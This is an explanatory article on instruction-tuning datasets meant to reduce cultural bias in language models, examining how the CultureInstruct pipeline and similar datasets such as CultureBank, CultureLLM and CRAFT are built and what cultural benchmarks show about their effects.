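# Instruction-tuning datasets meant to reduce cultural bias in language models: how they are made and what cultural benchmarks show

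## What cultural bias in a language model means, and what instruction tuning can change

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Much of that text comes from the web, where English and the habits of rich Western countries are overrepresented relative to their share of the world's population. The models' output leans the same way, which researchers call cultural bias. In recent years several groups have tried to correct it by training finished models further on questions and answers, mostly written by other models, about many cultures. *CULTUREINSTRUCT* (Pham, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the broadest of these datasets, CultureInstruct, and reports that training on it improved results on tests of cultural knowledge, opinions and preference for Western things. Whether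 such training works depends on how a model learns and on what "cultural bias" means.

### Pretraining, instruction tuning and adapters

Pretraining sets a model's weights, usually billions of numbers, and the model's behaviour depends on them. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program adjusts the weights to make the true next token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and many facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) notes that the training text limits this knowledge.

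A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is not the same as answering. Given a question, it may well produce four more questions. Instruction tuning deals with this by training the model further on pairs of a request *x* and a good answer *y*. People can write the pairs, but a stronger model often writes them instead, a practice that *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey of the field, lists under distillation. The program then minimises

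−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The request counts only as context, a point that *DKL* (2026) singles out as the difference between instruction tuning and training on plain text. This matters for cultural data. If a request contains a whole paragraph about a wedding custom and the right answer is "yes", the model gets practice in producing "yes". It gets no direct practice in producing the paragraph.

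Earlier studies reviewed in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) suggest that instruction tuning adds little to what a model learned in pretraining. One compared the probabilities that models gave to each token before and after tuning, and found that most of the shifts fell on stylistic words, such as connectives and transitions, while the content came from the untuned model. Another concluded that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it already has. Tuning can add new facts, but according to work cited in *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026), models learn them far more slowly than facts that fit their pretraining, and make more things up as they learn them.

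Most cultural fine-tuning also leaves the original weights alone. Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA freezes *W* and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and training touches only *A* and *B*. The rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its strength. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16.8 million weights, a rank of 8 means 65,536 new numbers to train, and a rank of 256 means 2.1 million. QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights in a coarse form, at 4 bits each. In one such run, which *Explaining Fine Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals A Knowledge Graph Driven Framework* (2025) describes, the trainable part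 came to 6.8 million weights out of 8.0 billion, or less than a tenth of one percent. Pham and colleagues used QLoRA too, with a rank of 256 for their smaller models and 128 for those of 70 billion weights or more. They blame the lower rank for the smaller gains of the large models.

### Three senses of cultural bias

The first sense of cultural bias is ignorance. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) quotes a request to explain the importance of the festival of Baisakh Purnima and of visiting Lumbini, taken from a dataset that volunteers around the world wrote. Baisakh Purnima is the full-moon day on which Buddhists celebrate the Buddha's birth, and Lumbini, in Nepal, is where tradition places it. A model that describes a harvest festival has made a factual error, which anyone could check in a reference book.

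The second kind of case concerns stated values, which can't be checked in a reference book. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion poll, ask people whether they agree that children have a duty to take care of an ill parent. Of the 1,200 people interviewed in Egypt in 2018, 81.5% agreed strongly, according to *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). Suppose a model answers this question many times as an Egyptian, and its answers are distributed like those of a sample of Americans. The model has made no factual mistake, and it may have plenty of accurate information about Egyptian families, but its answers reflect another population's values. Such answers can only be judged against a distribution of human answers.

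The third sense is a preference for Western names and things where nothing in the text calls for them. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, gave models Arabic sentences to complete and found that the models suggested alcoholic drinks even when the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. They point out that in everyday Arabic, going for a drink usually means coffee or tea. This bias can appear in a model's default completions even if the model correctly answers, when asked, that observant Muslims do not drink alcohol.

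A model can improve in one of these senses and hardly at all in another. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen2-Instruct 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on their dataset. Its accuracy on CulturalBench, a hard multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge, rose from 47.62% to 67.46%, but its answers to survey questions barely moved towards those of Chinese respondents. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions of answers are (zero when they are identical), fell from 64.47 to 63.05. That drop is small compared with that of Meta's Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B in the same experiment. Llama's divergence from the Chinese answers fell about four times as much, from 65.12 to 59.05, although its gain on CulturalBench was only about half of Qwen2's.

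Mistral-0.3-Instruct 7B, from the French company Mistral, gives a similar result for the third sense. It gained 16 points on CulturalBench, but its Cultural Bias Score fell by less than one point, from 50.38 to 49.54. That score measures how often a model rates a Western name or thing as more likely than an Arab one in an Arabic sentence. The result fits somewhat poorly with the view that instruction tuning changes habits and leaves knowledge mostly as it was. If that view is right, the habit should have been easier to change. It may be that the 16 points are not all new knowledge, that training in English, the only language of CultureInstruct, does little to change a habit in Arabic, or both.

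### The World Values Survey

Research in this area uses the World Values Survey, the source of the Egyptian figure, both as training material and as a test. The survey began in 1981 and puts a standard questionnaire to national samples, with questions on family, religion, work, democracy, gender and other topics. Its seventh wave surveyed more than 80,000 people in 64 countries and societies between 2017 and 2022, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* entry for the United States. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page gives its planned span as 2024–2026.

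Interviewers mostly visit people at home, but in the United States the seventh wave ran online and by telephone. People sometimes answer a visiting interviewer differently than they would answer online, so some of the difference between American answers and those from other countries may come from the survey method.

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned the survey's questions, and the answers people in a given country tend to give, into training pairs. They used these to make a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures, which could be switched on as needed, and then asked the adapted models to judge whether texts were offensive. With the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of unusable replies fell from 21.20% to 10.82%, but the average score on the task also fell, from 30.00 to 27.98. They interpret this as a sign that the survey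 data taught the model to follow instructions better without necessarily teaching it anything about values, and the figures support this interpretation.

Surveys also serve as tests. Researchers put a survey's questions to a model and compare its replies with the human ones, a procedure that *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) follows and examines. GlobalOpinionQA, which Pham and colleagues used for the divergence figures above, draws its roughly 2,500 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Using the same survey for training and testing is risky, because a model that does well may have learned the answers to those questions and little about the people who gave them.

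### What researchers use to stand for culture

A model can't be trained on "culture" directly, so researchers use stand-ins for it. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on the subject and found that none explicitly defined culture. Some of the papers' stand-ins identify a group of people, by characteristics such as region, language or religion, and others identify a part of life, such as food or etiquette. To identify the group, 37 papers used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) found that 36% of a different set of 57 papers used nationality as the stand-in.

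Countries are a convenient way to divide cultures because statistics come by country, but this hides the variation within each one. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, note that the default tofu pudding in China, sweet or salty, depends on whether one is in the south or the north. A dataset with one "Chinese" answer will be wrong for a few hundred million people. Some tests are even coarser. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, found one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

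Language is a worse guide to culture, at least on the question about children's duty to an ill parent. Mandarin is the main language of both mainland China and Taiwan, but 62% of respondents in IHSN's Chinese file agreed strongly that children have this duty, compared with 21.3% in its Taiwanese file. A gap remains when those who merely agreed are included, at 98% against 75%, so a reluctance to pick the extreme option could explain only part of the difference. Taiwan's share who agreed strongly is closer to the 23.7% in IHSN's Chilean file than to mainland China's. Arabic-speaking countries also differ, though by less, with 53.9% agreeing strongly in IHSN's Moroccan file and 81.5% in Egypt. These are raw counts of interviewees on a single question, and other questions may divide the world differently, but they show that a model answering "as an Arabic speaker" has no single set of answers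 to match.

A survey group is the set of people whom a polling firm reached. The World Values Survey (WVS) asks for a sample of adults aged 18 and over that covers at least 95% of the population, but WVS Indonesia notes that national teams may leave out regions with less than 1 to 3% of the people. This rule tends to exclude small and distinctive groups. According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*, Gallup Korea left out the island of Jeju on these grounds. The omission hardly affects a national average, but it is unfortunate for a study of culture because Jeju has its own language, which is now close to extinction.

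### Culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias

AlKhamissi and colleagues, who approach the subject from anthropology, sorted 20 cultural tests by the idea of culture that each one takes for granted. Their division has since caught on, and Sahu and colleagues used it to label 5.6 million pieces of training data and conversation. It has four parts:

- **Culture as knowledge**: facts, traditions and symbols that one can recall, such as foods and holidays.
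- **Culture as preference**: the moral, social and political attitudes of a group, which researchers usually take from surveys.
- **Culture as dynamics**: what people do with language and custom in a particular situation. Sahu and colleagues give the example of a shy traveller who asks how to approach Americans.
- **Culture as bias**: stereotypes. A typical test item names two people of different ethnic background, says only that both came to a courthouse, and asks which of them abstains from drugs.

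"Culture as preference" corresponds to stated values, the second sense above, and not to a model's preference for Western drinks in Arabic sentences. That preference is closer to "culture as bias" but doesn't quite fit there either, because mentioning beer in the wrong context doesn't stereotype anyone. Dynamics has no counterpart among the three senses. That gap reflects the state of the field. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that most of the prominent tests treat culture as facts or as survey attitudes, because these are easy to score.

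The boundaries between these categories are not sharp either. Sahu and colleagues had three people label the same texts, and the labelers' agreement on the cultural label ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The division is more useful for asking what a test leaves out than for deciding where a given sentence belongs.

### The claim as a chain of premises

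Pham and colleagues argue for their approach partly by elimination. Telling a model in the prompt to mind the user's culture works unreliably, they say, and further pretraining on other languages costs too much, which leaves instruction tuning. Spelled out, the case for a cultural instruction dataset runs as follows:

1. The model lacks cultural material.
2. An automatic pipeline can supply that material.
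3. Training on it makes the model absorb it.
4. The tests detect what the model has absorbed.
5. The model loses little else in the process.

All five must hold separately for knowledge, stated values and preferences, because the material differs in each case.

Researchers disagree about the first premise. Sahu and colleagues defend it, finding that cultural content decreases sharply in the later stages of training, and they object to methods that assume the knowledge is already there and only needs drawing out. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found that models had a good deal of cultural knowledge that their answers did not reflect. They asked three open models for advice in everyday situations from 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries better than those of the rest, by 22 to 26 percentage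 points. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points, so the models must have had some knowledge of the other countries. Between a quarter and two fifths of the answers still did not fully fit the documented norm. Missing knowledge may well explain some of these failures. The rest of the problem seems to be that the models default to the norms of English-speaking countries, and adding facts is not the natural way to fix that.

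Zhou and colleagues object to the second premise in principle. They argue that a pipeline that collects statements of the form "in this group, people believe such and such" collects stereotypes, because that is what people say about groups. This seems too strong as a reason to give up, since a stereotype can be true, as in their own example that Midwesterners say "pop" for a fizzy drink. But a pipeline that reads only text cannot tell true stereotypes from false ones, and a dataset of several hundred thousand examples will contain both.

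Evidence that instruction tuning adds facts slowly counts against the third premise. A narrower problem is that models that learn "A is B" do not reliably learn "B is A", as *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) notes. A model that has learned where the noodle soup pho comes from may therefore still fail to name pho when someone asks for a dish from northern Vietnam. The same study found that models learn new information better from varied restatements, which favours large datasets that cover a topic in several ways.

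In an experiment by Arif and colleagues, when the country was named, models picked the documented behaviour from two options 76 to 87% of the time, but produced it in open-ended answers only 58 to 75% of the time. A multiple-choice score therefore overstates how often a user would see that behaviour in a model's answers. Training on a test's format can also raise a model's score without adding to its knowledge.

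The fifth premise concerns catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains further on narrow data. Freezing the original weights does not rule this out, because the adapter's output is added to theirs at every step. The studies reviewed in *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* also found forgetting with LoRA.

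## From web pages to 430,000 instructions: the CultureInstruct pipeline

Pham and colleagues built CultureInstruct almost entirely by machine. They started from an existing collection of 2.5 billion documents, mostly web pages, filtered it down to 214,000 documents about culture, and had a language model write questions and answers from those. Then they removed near-duplicates and anything that closely matched their test questions.

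| Step | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 2,532 million documents | 12 million documents | 0.47% |
| fastText retrieval | 12 million documents | 214,000 documents | 1.8% |
| Generation | 214,000 documents | 1.5 million instructions | – |
| Near-duplicate removal | 1.5 million instructions | about 480,000 | 32% |
| Cluster pruning | about 480,000 instructions | just over 430,000 | 90% |
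| Decontamination | just over 430,000 instructions | about 430,000 | 99% |

The figure of 480,000 is calculated from the roughly 430,000 instructions left after pruning removed a tenth; Pham and colleagues do not report it. On these numbers, the keyword filter removes the most by far, more than 99.5% of all documents. Near-duplicate removal accounts for about 1.02 million of the 1.07 million discarded instructions, so roughly two out of three generated instructions closely repeated another one.

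### Dolma

The pipeline starts with Dolma, which Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) present in *Dolma* as an open corpus of three trillion tokens for pretraining research. They describe version 1.6, which has 4,367 million documents. The dataset's public page, Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma* (2023), lists 2,532.0 million for version 1.7, so Pham and colleagues evidently used that one. About 72% of version 1.7's documents are web pages, 15% come from the discussion site Reddit and 8% are computer code. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply only 6.2 million documents, or about 0.25%.

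Soldaini and colleagues had already filtered Dolma's web text heavily, and Pham and colleagues could not recover what was removed. In Dolma's main web source, a language detector scored each page, and only pages with an English score of at least 0.5 were kept, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. Soldaini and colleagues also dropped paragraphs that do not end in a punctuation mark, which removes navigation menus and page headers but presumably also ingredient lists and festival programmes. They also removed sentences that a classifier scored as hateful or obscene. They acknowledge that such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological" and that an English-only corpus reinforces the assumption that English is the default language.

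### The keyword filter

Pham and colleagues drew up keyword lists for eleven topics: general cultural knowledge, art, cuisine, cultural norms, festivals and national events, history, language, literature, music, religion, and social life. Their rule counts the keywords in a document and compares the counts with a threshold of three:

- With fewer than three keywords from the lists, the document is irrelevant.
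- With fewer than three keywords from the specific topics but more than three from the general list, it goes under general cultural knowledge.
- With more than three keywords from the specific topics, it goes under the topic whose keywords occur most often.

Here is an invented blog post to try the rule on:

> We celebrate Tet at my grandmother's house. She cooks for two days beforehand, and the food goes to the altar first. My aunt has the recipe for the rice cakes. We eat after a prayer for the ancestors, and there is food left over for a week. I'll post the recipe tomorrow.

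The post contains "food" twice and "recipe" twice, both from the cuisine list, plus one festival keyword ("celebration") and one religious keyword ("prayer"). Cuisine has the most of these six keywords from the specific topics, so the rule files the post under cuisine, although it is about the Vietnamese New Year and offerings to ancestors. If the writer had left out the recipe and mentioned food only once, the post would have exactly three keywords. The published rule doesn't cover that case, only fewer than three and more than three. If the writer had left out the recipe and named the dishes instead of writing "food", only two keywords would remain and the post would count as irrelevant, even though it would tell a reader more about Tet.

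The lists also let in pages that have nothing to do with culture. The music keywords include "media" (but not "music" on its own), so a news article that mentions the media four times could end up under music. The language keywords include "language" and "syntax", which would let in many programming tutorials.

The rule is so easy to satisfy that the low pass rate, only 0.47% of Dolma, is puzzling. A restaurant review that uses the word "food" four times would qualify. The last line of the procedure, which keeps the document with the highest number of keyword occurrences, may explain the low rate. If this means that Pham and colleagues ranked the documents and kept the top of the list, then a cutoff they do not report did most of the filtering, and long documents had an advantage.

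Sahu and colleagues had a language model label 860,000 documents from a web collection in 80 languages. It marked 65% of them as cultural, more than a hundred times the share above. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because their collection covers many languages and they count even a passing mention of a dish or a holiday. Still, a gap this large shows that the result depends heavily on how culture is defined.

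The keyword lists define culture by the vocabulary of people who write about it. The list for cultural norms has about 50 entries, including "cultural prescription" and "normative social behavior", which few people use when they describe their own families. This probably favours encyclopedia entries and school essays over first-hand accounts. The published samples fit that guess. They include a "topical guide" to Saint Kitts and Nevis and a list of Native American artists from Oklahoma. Social life is the smallest topic in the dataset. Pham and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such material on the public web, but keywords like "family structures" and "festive events" probably contributed.

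### Retrieval with fastText

From the remaining 12 million documents, Pham and colleagues kept those that resembled the examples in ten existing cultural datasets. To measure similarity, they trained fastText, a small and fast tool, on the ten datasets and used it to turn each document into an embedding, in this case a list of 300 numbers. Texts with similar wording get similar embeddings. Pham and colleagues do not report how similar a document had to be.

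| Dataset | Content | Also in the final training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Social and moral norms | No |
| NormBank | Social norms for particular situations | Yes |
| CultureBank | Cultural descriptions from Reddit and TikTok | Yes |
| CultureAtlas | Cultural knowledge from Wikipedia | No |
| MAPS | Proverbs and sayings | Yes |
| CALI | Pairs of sentences for culturally aware inference | No |
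| CANDLE | Cultural statements from web text | Yes |
| NormLens | Commonsense norms tied to images | No |
| Social IQa | Commonsense questions about social situations | No |
| ETHICS | Moral judgements | No |

Four of the ten datasets (Social Chemistry 101, NormLens, Social IQa and ETHICS) are about manners and morals in general. A page of advice on leaving a party early could resemble them closely without containing anything about a particular culture. The filter also finds more of what earlier researchers had already collected. If the ten datasets contain little about Chad, for example, a page about Chad has to pass the filter by resembling pages about other places.

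CANDLE's makers extracted it from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages that also contributes 250 million documents to Dolma, so the filter may have picked out some of the pages that CANDLE came from. Pham and colleagues use CANDLE to help choose documents, and they also train on its training set and use it as one of their tests.

### Turning documents into instructions

Pham and colleagues had new examples written rather than picking cultural examples out of an existing instruction dataset, which would have taken less work. Sahu and colleagues tried the easier approach with 474,800 examples and found no real gain on three cultural tests.

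*Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation* (Nayak, Nan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Bonito, the model that writes the instructions. Bonito takes a document and the name of a task type, such as multiple-choice question answering, and produces a question about the document together with an answer. To train it, the researchers took 38 existing datasets whose examples consist of a passage, a question and an answer. Such examples are normally used to train a model to answer the question, but Nayak and colleagues made the passage and task type the input, and the question and answer the output. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the resulting 1.65 million examples, which cover 16 task types.

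Bonito's purpose is to adapt a model to specialised text for which nobody has written questions, such as contracts or medical abstracts. On seven datasets of this kind, training on Bonito's questions raised the average score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 36.1 to 66.6. (The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of a model's output is right with how much of the right answer it finds.)

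A further experiment weakens the case for the method. Nayak and colleagues first trained the same model on ordinary examples of the same task types, unrelated to the specialised texts, and it scored 70.0. When they then added Bonito's questions about the specialised texts, the score stayed at 70.0. A version of Bonito trained only on the relevant task types did slightly better, adding 0.5 points to this model and 2.5 to another. They suspect that one of the three task types had little room left to improve. Even so, most of the original 30-point gain seems to have come from practice with the task and not from knowledge of the documents. These tests also gave the models the relevant passage. A test of cultural knowledge usually provides no passage, so Bonito's results are little evidence of whether its questions can teach a model facts to remember.

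Pham and colleagues found that the original Bonito made things up when given cultural documents, which they attribute to the many scientific texts in its training data. They therefore sampled 200 documents from each of the 11 topics and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one example of each of seven tasks for each document, 15,400 examples in all. Six of the tasks were among Bonito's original types: extractive question answering (where the answer appears in the text), multiple-choice questions, summarization, textual entailment (whether one statement follows from another), topic classification and sentence completion. The seventh was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the answer sets out its steps. Further training on these examples changed Bonito's output greatly, although they numbered less than 1% of its original training examples.

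Pham and colleagues compare the two models on a document about Vietnamese cuisine that describes the noodle soup pho. For extractive question answering, the original Bonito produced "How long does it take to cook Pho?" and the answer "A few minutes". The document gives no cooking time, and the broth takes hours. The retuned model asked for the characteristic flavours of Vietnamese cuisine and copied the document's list of them. For a title, the original model offered "Vietnam" and the retuned model "Vietnamese Cuisine". For sentence completion, the original model wrote that pho is traditionally served with a side plate of sprouts, herbs, lemon and chili, which is roughly true but goes beyond the document. The retuned model wrote that pho originates in North Vietnam, as the document states.

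So retuning trained Bonito to stick to the document, which is an improvement only when the document is right. One of the published samples reads like a student essay on reading in African-American families. It generalises freely about single parents and homes without books, and lists "arrogance" among the reasons few African Americans succeeded academically in earlier years. The retuned Bonito turned this essay into questions and answers that leave out the claim about arrogance but repeat as fact that African-American families often lack the habit of reading with their children. Zhou and colleagues had this kind of output in mind when they objected that such pipelines collect stereotypes.

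Running the retuned model on all 214,000 documents gave 1.5 million instructions, or about seven per document, which suggests one for each task. How much a model can learn from them varies a good deal by task, because only the answers count in training. In one sentence-completion example, the model has to supply "the United Kingdom" as the home of a large diaspora from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, so it practises producing the fact itself. In a topic-classification example, the text opens with the words "Japanese poetry", which is also the right answer, so a model can get it right without learning anything about Japan.

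Multiple-choice questions have a different weakness. One sample asks for a common greeting in Malaysia during Hari Raya Aidilfitri, the festival at the end of Ramadan. The answer given is just "C.", which stands for "Salam Aidilfitri". People do say that, but the options also include the usual greeting, "Selamat Hari Raya", so the question has more than one right answer, and the model practises producing a letter. Pham and colleagues do not report how many instructions of each task type survived the later steps.

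### Removing duplicates and test questions

To find near-duplicates, Pham and colleagues computed an embedding for every instruction with a second model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and compared every pair by cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b* this is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

that is, the product of the two lists of numbers, term by term and summed, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. Pham and colleagues treated any pair above 0.90 as duplicates.

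The CultureInstruct paper attributes the many duplicates to information repeated across web pages. The pipeline's design may also have contributed, because several task types put all or part of the document into the instruction. A summarization example and a topic example from the same page can therefore be nearly identical except for the question at the end. After all the cuts, an average of two out of seven instructions per document remained.

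A threshold of 0.90 could also remove questions worth keeping. Questions about what guests bring to a wedding in Laos and in Cambodia differ by a single word, so an embedding model might well score them above 0.90 even if the answers are different. Small countries next to well-documented ones would lose the most. Pham and colleagues do not report checking for such cases.

Next they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the embeddings of the remaining instructions into clusters. The number of clusters was the square root of half the number of instructions, or about 490, which makes an average of nearly 1,000 instructions per cluster. They then removed 10% of each cluster according to distance from its centre. They write that the most diverse examples remain, which implies that they removed the instructions nearest the centre, which are the most typical. This makes the dataset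 more varied, but an instruction can be far from the centre because it describes a rare custom or because it is garbled, and distance alone does not distinguish the two.

The last step was decontamination, the removal of training examples that match test questions. One check removed any instruction that shared ten consecutive words with a test question. For test questions of three to nine words, it required an exact match instead. A second check removed any instruction whose embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with a test question's. Together, the checks removed about 1% of the instructions, or some 4,000.

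These checks are reasonable, and stricter than word matching alone, since the embeddings should catch close rewordings. They don't remove instructions that state the same fact as a test question in quite different words, which is right because the training is meant to teach such facts. The weak spot is the public datasets that were added to the generated instructions. Pham and colleagues describe the checks as a step in producing the generated instructions, but describe no such step for the public datasets.

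### English only, with four datasets added

Every instruction in CultureInstruct is in English. Pham and colleagues call this a limitation and attribute it mainly to Bonito, which generates only English. They mention translation or a multilingual version of Bonito as possible fixes. Neither would be enough, because the source text from Dolma is also in English. A multilingual Bonito would still use English text about Ethiopia, for example, and translation would only put the resulting instructions into Amharic.

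English-language writing covers the world unevenly. Sahu and colleagues found that 18% of the English cultural documents in their web collection were about the United States and 8% about India, followed by the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada with 3 to 5% each. Of the Amharic documents, 73% were about Ethiopia, which is not among the top five countries in English. There is also some direct evidence that the language of the training data matters. *CulFiT* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on critiques of cultural answers in several languages. A version trained with English critiques alone scored lower, although leaving out the critiques altogether lowered scores further. Part of that difference may reflect a smaller amount of data.

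The models that Pham and colleagues tested did not train on the 430,000 instructions alone. To improve the dataset, they added four public ones: CultureBank, which makes up for the shortage of material on social life, NormBank, MAPS and the training set of CANDLE. This could change the balance considerably. They list 23,000 samples for CultureBank, 155,000 for NormBank and 1.1 million for CANDLE as a whole, but do not state how large CANDLE's training set is or in what proportions they mixed the data. If they used all of CANDLE, the generated instructions would make up only about a quarter of the mix. If they used very little of it, the share would be about 70%. (Both figures leave out MAPS, whose size they do not give.)

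No experiment in Pham and colleagues separates the effects of these parts. They compare the original and retuned Bonito on the rated quality of their instructions, but don't train a model on each set. They also try adding Magpie, a general-purpose instruction dataset, to limit the loss of other abilities. They report no model trained on only the generated instructions or only the four public datasets, so a gain reported for "CultureInstruct" could come from the pipeline, from CultureBank and the other public datasets, or from both. The source of a gain is least certain on the CANDLE test, because the added data includes that test's training set.

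Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) came closest to an outside check in *CAReDiO*, where they compared CultureInstruct with their own dataset. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT, on 46,878 CultureInstruct samples, about 11% of the total. Both models then did worse on the hard version of CulturalBench than before the training. This does not show that the pipeline's output is useless, because Yao and colleagues used different models and far fewer examples, and they do not specify whether their samples included any of the four added datasets. They also could not select examples by country, as they did with most of the other datasets, because CultureInstruct does not explicitly label which culture an instruction is about.

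## Other starting material: surveys, online communities, encyclopedias and texts in many languages

CultureInstruct starts from general web pages, and its examples carry no label for the culture they describe. Most other cultural datasets start from material with a known origin, such as a country's survey answers, posts in an online community or encyclopedia entries in Japanese. A language model then writes questions and answers from these pieces of material, which researchers call seeds. The model usually has a Western bias too, so the seeds have to counteract it. Datasets differ a good deal in how much the seeds contribute compared with the model.

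### Survey items and staged conversations

CultureLLM, from early 2024, is one of the older datasets of this kind. According to *CulFiT*, it uses questions from the World Values Survey as seeds and generates variants with the same meaning. Because the survey supplies the content, the model can invent little, but the range of subjects is narrow. For example, a hundred versions of the question about children's duty to an ill parent still teach a model only one thing about Egypt. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) object in *CRAFT* that such questions cover few sides of culture, however many variants a model writes.

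CulturePark followed a few months later. It is also based on the survey, but its examples come from conversations between several language-model agents. The agents supply the arguments and examples, and nobody from the cultures in question takes part.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Mining*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CultureLLM's data and gave it four cultural tests. Its score rose from 34.75 to 38.99 on the hard version of CulturalBench but fell by two to three points on the other three tests. On BLEnD, which tests everyday knowledge such as food and pastimes, it fell from 77.12 to 74.75. They were comparing CultureLLM with their own dataset, but they used the same base model throughout. The result fits Wang and colleagues' objection, since opinion questions contain little about what people eat or do at weekends. Adilazuarda and colleagues found something similar with their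 survey-trained adapters, which followed instructions better but scored lower on the task.

### Posts from TikTok and Reddit

CultureBank, also from 2024 and one of the datasets added to CultureInstruct, draws on TikTok and Reddit posts about culture. Its makers trained a classifier to sort the cultural content, then used a language model mainly to summarise it into about 23,000 entries, each with the same 11 fields.

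The evidence on whether CultureBank helps is mixed. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, it raised the same Qwen model's score on hard CulturalBench to 40.13 and lowered none of its other scores. A test on a single country was less favourable. In *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared CultureBank with a dataset they had built from South Korea's social studies curriculum. Language models turned 158 of the curriculum's learning outcomes into 2,844 questions in Korean, English, Chinese and Japanese. Four open models answered each question at three levels of difficulty, producing 34,128 question-answer pairs. Yoo and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on each dataset in turn and tested it on CLIcK, which covers knowledge of Korean culture, and KorNAT, which covers agreement with Korean social values and common knowledge.

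| Training data | CLIcK | KorNAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 67.9 |
| CultureBank | 61.1 | 65.5 |
| General questions translated into Korean | 61.5 | 68.2 |
| The curriculum itself | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| The same pipeline without the curriculum | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| The full pipeline | 66.2 | 74.4 |

CultureBank helped no more than general questions with no cultural purpose. Yoo and colleagues suggest that its posts mostly describe how outsiders, such as travellers with culture shock, react to a culture, and rarely describe a society's own norms. That is plausible, but the comparison is also somewhat unfair because CultureBank covers many countries and can contain only a limited amount about Korea.

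In the row without the curriculum, the models wrote about Korea with no source, and their text still produced 4.9 of the 7.5 points gained on CLIcK and 5.7 of the 6.5 gained on KorNAT. So the curriculum contributed at most about a third of the gain. The writing models evidently knew a lot about Korea already. A seed would probably matter more for a country they know less about, such as Chad, but nobody has run that experiment.

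*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,885 CultureBank scenarios to test a different way of using seeds. One model was trained from 610 statements of norms in 124 countries and regions to name the norms that apply in a situation. A second, unchanged model then read these norms before answering. On SafeWorld, another cultural test, the share of answers that reflected a relevant norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. Training the answering model directly on the same scenarios gave only 58.8%. However, a norm-writing model with no cultural training raised the share to 72.7%, so the seeds account for about 4 of the 24 points. Some of the remaining gain may come from the norm-writing model's size, which was more than twice that of the answering model.

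### Regional keywords

Wang and colleagues' CRAFT method resembles the CultureInstruct pipeline on a smaller scale, but its keywords differ. For each of three countries, they listed at least 150 names of local things, such as "HDB flats" (public housing) and "Merlion" (the half-lion, half-fish that is the city's emblem) for Singapore. Residents use these words when they write about their own lives, which isn't true of much of CultureInstruct's list.

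Wang and colleagues cut a large English web collection into passages of up to 512 tokens and kept those with at least two keywords. From over 200 billion tokens, they got 35,000 passages each for Singapore and the United States and 25,000 for the Philippines. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, wrote a question about each passage and answered it with the passage in view. As an alternative, ChatGPT-3.5 answered the same questions without seeing the passage. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 20,000 question-answer pairs for one country, mixed with 50,000 general instructions. They also trained a control on the general instructions alone. The figures below are for answers written with the passage in view.

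| Fine-tuning data | Singapore test | Philippines test | US test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 48.6 | 60.9 |
| General instructions only | 62.6 | 46.4 | 65.5 |
| General + Singapore | 68.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
| General + Philippines | 64.3 | 49.2 | 65.4 |
| General + United States | 65.3 | 48.4 | 67.1 |

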